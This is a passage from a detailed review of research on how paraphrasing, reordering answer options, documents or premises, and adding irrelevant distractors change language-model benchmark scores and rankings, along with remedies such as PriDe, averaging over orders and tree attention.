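Changing the prompt in one way altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases in Brittlebench. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by contrast, reports that rankings stayed largely the same under paraphrasing. That study tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test, got more than one answer across the six wordings. Even so, the rankings before and after paraphrasing had a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on all six tests. (Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap.)

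| Study | Models ranked | How the wording changed | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | 11 or 16 | One instruction template for the whole test | Kendall's W of 0.27 to 0.87 |
| Romanou and colleagues | 6 | One type of change for the whole test | Average rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.97 |
| *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* | 34 | A random wording for each question | Kendall's tau above 0.9 |

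The contradiction comes partly from different definitions of a changed ranking. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 allows 28 of those pairs to swap places. Brittlebench counts any swap as a change, so a ranking with a tau of 0.9 would count as changed. But many of the changes Brittlebench found were small. If two neighbours among six models swap places, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.94. The average correlation for the three types of paraphrase was 0.84 to 0.89, equivalent to about two such swaps.

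The models in the larger study were also further apart, with average scores from 24% to 87%, and no plausible paraphrase will move a model from one end of that range to the other. Brittlebench compares fewer models, some of them nearly tied. When scores were averaged over its six tests, changing the sentence structure reversed the order of only one pair, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had started 1.7 points apart. Quotation marks had a larger effect, lowering Qwen3 8B from 78.5% to 62.0% and leaving it 6.5 points behind the 4B model it had been beating.

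The most important difference is whether the effects on individual questions can cancel out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and, on 200 of them, a model is right with half of the possible wordings and wrong with the other half. If every question gets its own random wording, the score will vary with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others. The larger study used the median of 1,000 such random mixtures, which removes nearly all of this variation. But if every question gets the same instruction or the same stray quotation marks, that one change may confuse the model on hundreds of questions at once.

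*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that, in tests of four models, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, meaning that a template helped on some examples and hurt on others. A single template was rarely the best or the worst on all of them. Such effects can change the answers that individual users get while barely changing a leaderboard.

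A ranking based on one wording is reasonably reliable for models that are many points apart, if the prompt format suits all of them. A lead of a point or two may disappear when the wording changes.

The scores were less stable than the rankings. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, and only one did better. Models were somewhat more likely to lose accuracy on older tests, which the study suggests they may have seen during training, but with only six tests to compare, the correlation was not significant.

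### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen 3 with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The table shows the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across paraphrases. Each cell gives the percentage without reasoning, then the percentage with it.

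| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
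| 32 billion | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

Averaged over the four tests, larger models were more stable and reasoning helped, as Faghih and colleagues conclude. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning made four of the six models less stable, including the three largest. It also didn't improve the accuracy of those three, which scored 5% or less with or without it. Reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it can't supply the obscure facts needed for SimpleQA if the model never learned them.

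On the other three tests, reasoning usually raised accuracy as well, which accounts for part of the gain in stability. The gain can still be large in practice. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B's worst-variant accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, while its accuracy on the original wording rose from 65.2% to 81.8%. (The reasoning run covers 275 questions and the other 388, so the comparison is not exact.)

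Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that larger models weren't reliably steadier across prompts among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The four prompts differed in wording, framing, worked examples and the position of the instruction, and the position had a large effect of its own. Over five tests, the correlation between a model's size and the spread in its scores across prompts ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, where a negative value means that larger models are steadier. With only ten models, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

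Models differed in robustness far more than their size would predict. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral 7B. A model's robustness could also vary by task. Qwen2.5 3B had the smallest spread of the ten models on SST-2, at 3 points, but its spread was 61 points when it sorted news stories by topic.

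Results on whether larger models are more robust are also mixed. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.1 70B lost about half as many points as the 8B version when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, but only slightly fewer when the prompt contained typos. Among the Qwen models, the 8B version was the most sensitive to quotation marks. Cao and colleagues, who built the paraphrase test RobustAlpacaEval, found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly from the 7B to the 70B version of Llama 2, according to Sadrieh.

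The relation between accuracy and consistency can reverse among weak models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a correlation between the two of 0.79 among models with over 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones. Six of the smaller models scored almost identically, near chance, on every test, as they would if they always chose the same option number. A model that does this is perfectly consistent, like the dummy baseline of Elazar and colleagues, so including several of them lowers the correlation.

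In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, less sensitive to typos, deleted function words or extra spaces in questions. These changes lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning reduced the loss by only 0.4 points, which is statistically significant but of little practical use.

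Romanou and colleagues think that reasoning protects a model against altered text only if the text doesn't disrupt the reasoning itself. GPT-5 rated the reasoning on altered questions two to three points lower on a 100-point scale, and higher-rated reasoning led to the right answer more often. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer when it rated the reasoning, so it may have rated reasoning lower for leading to a different answer. This makes the link between ratings and accuracy weaker evidence for their view.

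The newest commercial models in these comparisons are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. The results for LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 are mainly of historical interest, and the best systems have since overtaken GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 too. Models from the second half of 2026 may well be less sensitive to rewording, if only because they make fewer mistakes, but these figures can't show by how much.

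### Paraphrasing and training as remedies

A model that can answer a question in one wording but not in another might do better if it considers several wordings itself. Faghih and colleagues tested this idea, which they call self-paraphrasing, on part of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user meant, and give one final answer.

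The share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models, but wrong answers often rose much more:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |
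| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |

With self-paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 gave 3 more correct answers per hundred questions, but also 29 more incorrect ones. It had previously declined to answer about half of the questions, and self-paraphrasing seems mainly to have made it, like the two Qwen models, guess more often. GPT-4.1 gave slightly more correct answers and almost no more incorrect ones, while GPT-4o became more cautious. The experiment measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes a model's answers agree more often when users phrase the question differently.

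Another option is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 averaged 77.3% over the variants but scored 82.1% by majority vote, slightly above its 80.6% on the original questions. The other 12 models scored lower by majority vote than on the original questions. Voting protects against an unlucky wording but takes several runs per answer.

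Sadrieh tried to remove the sensitivity to rewording during training. When a model trains on several phrasings of the same example, each phrasing produces its own change to the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh adapted two methods for combining separately trained models, which keep only the changes in the majority direction. When all of a model's parameters were trained, this nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on more phrasings raised average accuracy further but didn't reliably reduce that variance.

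## Changing the order of options, examples, premises and documents

A prompt has to present its parts in some order, even when the order doesn't matter to the task. Cheng and colleagues describe a prompt as a fixed opening, a fixed ending and a set of complete units in between, such as answer options or documents. Rearranging the units tests robustness only if the correct answer stays the same, which depends on what the units are.

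| What moves | Order is harmless when | Order matters when |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | each option is a separate answer | an option refers to others ("all of the above", "both A and B") |
| Worked examples in the prompt | the examples are independent | a later example builds on an earlier one or corrects it |
| Premises of a problem | all the facts hold at the same time | the text tells events in sequence, or a pronoun refers back |
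| Retrieved documents | the documents are unranked sources | they run from oldest to newest, or from best to worst match |
| The instruction | a single instruction comes before or after the text | several instructions conflict and their order sets the priority |

Survey scales are a borderline case because their options have a conventional order, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". *Stance Drift* (2026) suggests treating any effect of that order as part of how questionnaires work in real life. Reversing the scale changed one of the study's summary scores only from 0.570 to 0.584.

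### Flip rates, worst orders and position curves

The flip rate is calculated for orders as it is for paraphrases, but for answer options it must be based on the content of the chosen option, not its letter. If "Paris" moves from B to C, a steady model that chose B should now choose C. A model that guesses at random among four options will give different answers to two orders 75% of the time. Worst-order accuracy is worst-variant accuracy with orders as the variants.

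Researchers who study document order more often plot accuracy against the position of the one document that contains the answer. *Mixing Matters* (2026) moves this key document through all ten positions in the prompt while keeping the question and the nine irrelevant documents fixed. A prompt without the key document shows how many questions the model can answer anyway. Accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle measures primacy, and accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle measures recency.

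If accuracy clearly differs between positions, the model is sensitive to order. But a flat curve doesn't show that the model is insensitive, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, as they did between the templates in the five-by-three table. The curve also covers only ten of the millions of possible orders, because the other documents stay in the same sequence. When *Mixing Matters* shuffled those documents on 200 questions, mean accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, but individual answers may have changed more.

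In practice, changes in individual answers can cancel out in the overall rate. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options of a social-bias test in which "unknown" was one of the choices. Using a single rotation misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved.

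### Preference for a position or for a letter

In *PageRecall* (2026), a model answering 50 multiple-choice questions chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It may have favoured the letter D or the last place on the list. Moving the option texts around while keeping the labels in the order A, B, C, D shows that something other than content affects the model's choices, but it can't show whether that is the letter or the position, because D is still last. To distinguish the two, a tester has to list the labels in another order, replace them or remove them.

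The most influential early account came from Zheng and colleagues, who, according to *Off-Target Effects*, traced the preference to "token bias", meaning that a model gives extra probability to certain letters used as option labels. If so, the preference should move when the labels change. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined this prediction on legal questions and concluded that the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second".

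Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of getting an answer from LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 191 image questions described earlier:

| How the model answers | Correct in every order | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a letter | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Sees the letters, but its score comes from the option's text | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| Sees no letters | 28.3% | 61.3% |

Letters were responsible for much of the instability in this model, but without them the answer still changed on 39% of the questions.

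*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rest to two standard parts of a language model. Causal attention lets each token use information only from earlier tokens, so the model processes the third option in light of the first two, but not the reverse. Position embedding gives the model each token's position. Cheng and colleagues intervened on both parts in three models and found that they were the main causes, while rounding in the computer's arithmetic contributed less.

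### How PriDe estimates a preference and removes it

Zheng and colleagues also proposed PriDe, a correction that needs no correct answers. It asks a small sample of questions, typically 5% of the test, in several orders so that every option occupies every slot once. For each question, it then calculates

prior for slot k ∝ geometric mean, over the orders, of the probability the model gives to slot k

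and averages these priors over the sample. On all other questions it divides the prior out:

corrected probability of slot k ∝ probability of slot k / prior for slot k

Suppose a question has two options, and a model favours slot 1 over slot 2 by two to one and the right answer over the wrong one by three to two. The right answer gets 75% of the probability when it comes first but only 43% when it comes second, so in the second order the model chooses the wrong one.

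The geometric mean is √(0.75 × 0.57) = 0.65 for slot 1 and √(0.25 × 0.43) = 0.33 for slot 2. Their two-to-one ratio is the slot preference, because each option has been in each slot once and the effect of content cancels out. Dividing the 57% and 43% by this prior and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 40% and 60%, so the right answer now has the higher probability.

PriDe applies the same correction to every question, so it can't correct a model that favours the first slot on some questions and the last on others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found signs of this in Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options without writing any text. Swapping the order of the two statements in a pair changed Jev's choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Jev leaned towards the second-listed statement in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the other. Random variation explains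 little of this, since Jev repeated its choice on 98.6% of 493 identical requests.

### How much answers depend on option order

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports one of the highest flip rates. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested Google's medical model MedGemma 4B on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They shuffled the options, rotated them by one or two places, or swapped wrong options while leaving the right one in place. On average, the model's answer changed on 59.1% of questions. In one case, the model correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. After a shuffle moved that artery to A, the model still answered B, which was now a different artery.

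Rotation lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points, compared with 8.9 for swapping wrong options. These figures need confirmation. The model scored 47.6% in the original order, so a fall of 27.4 points would leave about 20%, which is below chance. When Sadanandan and Behzadan asked 1,000 of the questions in four orders, accuracy averaged 45.1%, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep fall.

The method of extracting answers also mattered. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters directly, without having the model write a reply, raised accuracy to 51.8%. Position bias, measured as the average gap between how often the model chose each letter and how often that letter was right, fell from 0.137 to 0.013.

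In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested two even smaller models, using eight orders for each of 1,200 questions from four tests. They found lower flip rates of 42% for Qwen3 0.6B and 28% for Qwen3 1.7B. At least one of the eight orders produced a different answer on 77% of the questions for the 0.6B model and 55% for the 1.7B model.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They placed the correct option of every MMLU question first, then second, third and fourth, and measured accuracy each time. The table shows the accuracy gap in points between the best and worst positions, with extended reasoning switched off.

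| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, and step-by-step reasoning helped most models. Worked examples made Qwen3 1.7B much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a set of examples can itself bias a model, for instance if the letters of the correct answers are unevenly distributed. Problems also persisted in other languages, with GPT-5.2 showing a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese under step-by-step prompting.

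Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position bias because accuracy hardly changed with the position of the right answer. But overall accuracy can stay the same even when answers to individual questions change. Longer reasoning also does not always reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang, *More Thinking, More Bias*, as a counterexample.

A high score can also make a model look less sensitive than it is. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Jev's flip rate was 0.6% on ARC (97.8% accuracy), 2.1% on MMLU (91.8%) and 9.6% on the harder MMLU-Pro (81.3%). A tester who used only ARC would conclude that option order does not affect Jev's answers. Tamba argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (2026) that near-perfect scores conceal this sensitivity, and provides a tool that runs each question with its options in every order.

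Order can affect correctness most at middling accuracy, because the variance within an item peaks when a model gets it right in half of the orders. A preference for particular positions may still be strongest in the weakest models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found such a preference among models that check answers about videos, but only below a threshold of ability. Accuracy and a drift towards the first option had a rank correlation of −0.95 across ten configurations, but the trend disappeared without the weakest model.

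### Ten decision models

Jev is one of the ten "decision models" that Liu and colleagues tested. A decision model reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. Developers use these models inside larger systems, for example to route a customer's request or pick an agent's next tool. Often another program sets the order of the list and no person reviews the choice.

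On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the ten models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. The tests used only the Latin-square orders described earlier, so the true losses are at least as large. The table compares five of the models on MMLU-Pro and on CLINC150, where the task is to pick the purpose of a user's request from 151 possibilities. Each cell gives average accuracy, worst-order accuracy and flip rate.

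| Model | MMLU-Pro, up to 10 options | CLINC150, 151 options |
|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 77.3%, 66.9%, 11.4% | 95.6%, 93.0%, 1.1% |
| Jev | 81.3%, 69.8%, 9.6% | 88.3%, 71.4%, 5.4% |
| Elephant 9B | 67.1%, 55.5%, 14.1% | 95.2%, 88.5%, 2.0% |
| d3-mini 4.5B | 56.5%, 45.4%, 16.2% | 94.9%, 88.5%, 1.9% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 56.2%, 35.1%, 37.9% | 85.6%, 37.8%, 13.5% |

Larger models tended to be more robust, but Mammoth 27B still lost 10.4 points on MMLU-Pro, only about 3 fewer than a model with 2.2 billion parameters.

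Liu and colleagues also shortened the lists while keeping the same questions. On CLINC150, the gap between the OpenAI service's average and worst-order accuracy grew from 2.1 points with 4 options to 4.0 with 20, 19.1 with 50 and 47.8 with 151. Mammoth's gap was zero with up to 50 options and 2.6 points with 151. On MASSIVE, a similar test, Intern-Decision 4B kept 96.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 7.5% with 60.

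Longer lists were also tested in more orders, which inflates the growth. The OpenAI service's flip rate, the share of questions on which two orders produced different answers, was 13.5% on CLINC150 and 37.9% on MMLU-Pro, even though its worst-order accuracy was similar on both. A developer with a fixed list of 151 purposes should therefore expect much less trouble than the 47.8-point gap suggests. If the order changes on every call, however, repeated requests will keep exposing different errors.

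Errors also add up when a task takes several decisions. Liu and colleagues used 190 tasks of at least five steps from Mind2Web, in which a model must choose the right element of a web page at each step. A task counted as successful only if every step so far was right. In the worst case, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step but 53.8% by the fifth. That is close to the 55% (0.888^5) expected if it had kept 88.8% at each step independently. Eight of the ten models kept less than half by the fifth step. By the tenth step, two different orders led to different sequences of choices more than half the time for nine models, and 46.6% of the time for the most consistent one.

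At every step, the test gave the model the correct earlier actions, even if the model had chosen different ones. On a live website, a wrong click would lead to a different page, and the agent might then recover or get further from its goal. The experiment therefore measures how separate mistakes add up, but not what happens when an agent acts on them.

### Averaging over orders

The simplest way to correct for a model's preference for certain answer slots is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and combine the answers. Khan and colleagues give an example in which a compressed version of Qwen3 0.6B had to say which items would be most useful during a power failure. It chose slot A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, was in that slot. The researchers then averaged each option's probability over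 the four rotations, which cancelled out the slot preference and left the model's weak preference for the right content. Flashlights and batteries averaged 0.38, and the runner-up averaged 0.24.

With uncompressed models, averaging four rotations raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for Qwen3 0.6B and from 67.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3 1.7B. The answers still weren't fully stable. When Khan and colleagues compared this average with the average over four rotations of the reversed list, the two disagreed on 19% of questions for the 0.6B model and 15% for the 1.7B model.

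A majority vote across different orders also works when probabilities are unavailable. Voting across four orders raised MedGemma's accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%. Voting across three raised the accuracy of the system in *PageRecall* from 84% to 92%, though that improvement comes from four changed answers out of 50.

### Eight remedies on one model

Liu and colleagues compared eight remedies on the same decision model, which they built from Qwen3 1.7B. The table gives results averaged over seven tests. It omits the method of averaging over all rotations, which took too much computation to run on the longest lists.

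| Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-order accuracy | Flip rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 57.5% | 12.7% | |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 55.4% | 13.0% | A few extra runs |
| Separate temperature for each position | 68.0% | 57.5% | 12.6% | Labelled examples |
| Training twice on reshuffled options | 68.6% | 58.8% | 11.6% | Double the training |
| Averaging eight random orders | 68.7% | 65.1% | 4.7% | Eight runs per question |
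| Shortlisting, then averaging rotations | 68.5% | 68.5% | 0% | 14 to 32 times as many tokens |
| Encoding options separately | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0% | Lower accuracy |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0% | 20% more time per training step |

PriDe made worst-order accuracy slightly lower. Liu and colleagues infer that the model's instability came mainly from effects specific to each question, which no single correction can remove. PriDe did the most harm on the three tests with 200 or 300 questions and long lists. On CLINC150, PriDe had to estimate preferences for 151 positions from 5% of the test, which is only ten questions. Adjusting the temperature for each position has the same limitation.

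Reshuffling the options between rounds of training helped a little, but repeated training lowered average accuracy on the three tests that the training data didn't cover, from 59.5% to 58.7% after two rounds and 57.1% after four. A control model trained for four rounds on a fixed order was less stable than the original, so the reshuffling itself was useful.

Each doubling of the number of random orders averaged reduced instability further but also doubled the compute. Averaging over rotations was less efficient. On MMLU-Pro, ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points between average and worst-order accuracy, compared with 7.8 for eight random orders. Rotation changes each option's position but mostly keeps the same options next to each other, which may preserve some of the bias.

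The shortlisting method first asks the model about each option alone, then keeps the most promising ones and averages over rotations of that shortlist. Because the first stage never shows a list, the original order can't influence the result. But the method processed only 0.36 questions per second on CLINC150, compared with about 30 for the unmodified model.

The last two remedies change how the model reads the options. Separate encoding processes each option without the question or the other options, then compares it with the question. This guarantees stable answers but loses details. On questions with a negation ("which is NOT ..."), the method scored 44.4%, against 68.0% for the original model.

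Tree attention keeps the question in view. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the question as usual.
2. It reads each option as a separate branch. The words in an option can draw on the question and on earlier words in that option, but not on other options. Position numbers restart for every branch, so if the question takes up 20 tokens, every option begins at position 21.
3. A final token draws on the question and all the options, and the model compares it with each option to produce the probabilities.

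Reordering the list does not change the calculation. The design matched the original model's speed on CLINC150, but on long texts it took about 600 milliseconds per question, compared with about 410 for the original. When Liu and colleagues added it to the finished model without retraining, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

These results come from one family of models and one training method. Tree attention discards order even when order carries meaning, so a model that uses it can't tell which options are "above" in "all of the above". Users of a hosted chatbot can't change how it processes a prompt, so they are limited to averaging or voting. Cheng and colleagues adapted a similar design to three models that read images and text. It made answers much more stable but less accurate, and they recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the altered models to imitate the originals' answer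 probabilities.

### Worked examples and premises

Researchers paid attention to the order of worked examples before the order of options. In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the examples in a prompt could move a model from nearly the best published performance to chance, as Liu and colleagues recount. Those were early models that depended on examples to understand the task. There is less recent evidence. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a LLaVA model that described a picture as "A man with blonde hair" under one order of examples and "A woman with blonde hair" under another, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

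In the best-known early study of premise order, Chen and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that models solved logic problems most reliably when the premises followed the order of the proof. Shuffling the premises could lower accuracy by more than 30%, although the problem was logically the same.

In a test closer to everyday use, Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, turned the records of children with suspected appendicitis into short notes, swapped the first and second halves, and asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for a diagnosis. They report that the models performed markedly worse after the swap. But another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had rewritten both versions to make them sound natural, and 17 of the 31 rewritten notes that were checked contained at least one omission, contradiction or other departure from the record. The two versions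 of a note may therefore differ in their facts as well as their order, which may explain some of the decline.

### Retrieved documents and "lost in the middle"

Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more accurate when the document with the answer was at the beginning or end of the prompt. Its accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle.

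Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with 20 documents per question. Most curves were still U-shaped, but much shallower. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Each position had only 500 questions, so a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. Extended reasoning flattened the curves further. In about two-thirds of the cases where extended reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the model without it had failed to resolve conflicting documents or to identify the most relevant one.

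Whether models do worst in the middle of a document can depend on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test with long documents, found the usual dip in the middle when models had to find a word or paragraph, but most models did best there when they had to choose a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to superficial clues, because sentences in the middle tend to contain concrete facts that match their neighbours, while opening and closing sentences resemble one another. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) found that position effects also vary with the model and the language.

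Very long lists can still cause severe problems for recent models. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected almost nothing beyond the first 100 candidates when choosing promising steels from a long list. Splitting the list into small batches spread its choices more evenly.

### The place of the instruction

A template can put the instruction before or after the text it applies to, and papers rarely report which order they used. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared a template that puts the instruction and the list of labels before the text against three that keep the instruction next to the question. They used 500 examples per test and five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

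On two tests with short inputs, AG News (sorting news by topic) and SST-2, moving the instruction lowered accuracy for every model, by 6 to 47 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, and Phi-4-mini had the smallest, from 92.1% to 86.0% on SST-2. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, which have longer questions, accuracy changed by at most 6.3 points in either direction.

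Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may treat a sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue instead of text to classify, but they didn't test this. With the instruction moved, Mistral 7B scored 43.4% on SST-2, below the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with some replies not being valid labels. The comparison also involves more than position, because one of the three other templates included worked examples, which may have raised the score used as the baseline.

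## Adding distractors to the context

A distractor is added text that leaves the original prompt intact, doesn't change the correct answer and doesn't help the model find it. The sentence about the shop's age in the pencil-and-notebook problem is one example. Researchers use many other kinds, listed here from least to most closely related to the question.

| Kind of distractor | Example |
|---|---|
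| Filler | "The grass is green. The sky is blue," repeated many times |
| Off-topic sentence | A stranger's shoe size, in a problem about fairground tickets |
| Random document | An arbitrary passage from Wikipedia |
| Earlier chat | An unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot |
| Same-topic passage | A search result about the subject of the question that lacks the answer |
| Clause with a plausible but unused number | "Two of the pencils are slightly shorter than the third," in a problem about their price |

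More closely related text usually does more harm, but it can also give a hint. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the model's raw score for "Berlin". "Computers are useful" lowered the score by 1.1, while "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8. The sentence about Paris doesn't mention Germany, but it shows that the blank needs a city. In a similar case from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but adding a sentence beforehand about people speaking Russian in Russia shifted it towards "Spanish".

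A number in an irrelevant sentence can also help a model by accident. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Jeanne needs 13 tickets for three rides and has 5, so she must buy 8 more. The irrelevant sentence says that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station, so a model that copied that number would get the problem right.

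### One problem with three distractors

In the shop problem, pencils cost 2 dollars, notebooks cost 5 dollars, and Mia buys three pencils and one notebook.

| Added text | Correct working | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The grass is green. The sky is blue. | 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 | None, as there is no number to misuse |
| Jack's shoe size is 9. | 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 | 3 × 2 + 5 + 9 = 20 |
| Two of the pencils are slightly shorter than the third. | 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 | (3 − 2) × 2 + 5 = 7 |

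Adding a shoe size to a bill makes no sense. The sentence about the shorter pencils is more likely to mislead a model because it concerns things Mia is buying and suggests subtraction.

A distractor can also cause a mistake even when the model doesn't use its number in the calculation. In another of Shi and colleagues' problems, a bar of soap costs 8 dollars and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs 48 dollars. The added sentence says a neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Under three prompting methods, an early OpenAI model answered 96, 960 and 192 dollars. It used the 10 only in its working for 960. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that distractors affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

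### Typical and worst distractors

GSM-IC, a test by Shi and colleagues, was the first large study of this kind on chat-era prompting methods. They took 100 problems from GSM8K and made new versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. The sentences varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, and in the size of the number they contained. The main experiments used 4,000 of these new problems, about 40 for each original.

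The simplest measure is the accuracy drop. With step-by-step prompting, the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones:

accuracy drop = 95.0 − 72.4 = 22.6 points

Shi and colleagues also report relative accuracy, the share of the original score that remains (1 minus the relative drop):

relative accuracy = 72.4 / 95.0 = 76%

Their "macro accuracy" is worst-variant accuracy, with distractors as the variants. For the same model and prompt, the results depend heavily on which distractors count:

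| Distractors used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Off-topic sentences | 80.7% |
| A random sentence from the whole set | 72.4% |
| Sentences on the problem's topic | 63.1% |
| The most damaging of about 40 sentences for each problem | 6.0% |

A fixed distractor suits a developer who knows what extra text a product will add, such as the same legal notice on every document. Drawing distractors at random from a pool estimates the typical effect if the pool resembles the text the model will see in use. Choosing the most damaging distractor for each problem measures how much harm an adversary could do with the same pool. If a tester picks the distractors that made one model fail and then uses them to compare several models, that model will be at a disadvantage.

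The 95.0% starting score also somewhat overstates how well the prompt works, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same prompt scored about 60% on a broader set of GSM8K problems. Some of the successes will have been fragile, so even a harmless change would probably have lowered the score. This selection effect can't explain why on-topic sentences lowered the score so much more than off-topic ones.

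### Separating distraction from length

A distractor makes the prompt longer, and models can do worse on long prompts whatever the extra text contains. A tester can separate the two effects by adding filler of the same length as the distractor:

loss from length = accuracy on the original − accuracy with filler

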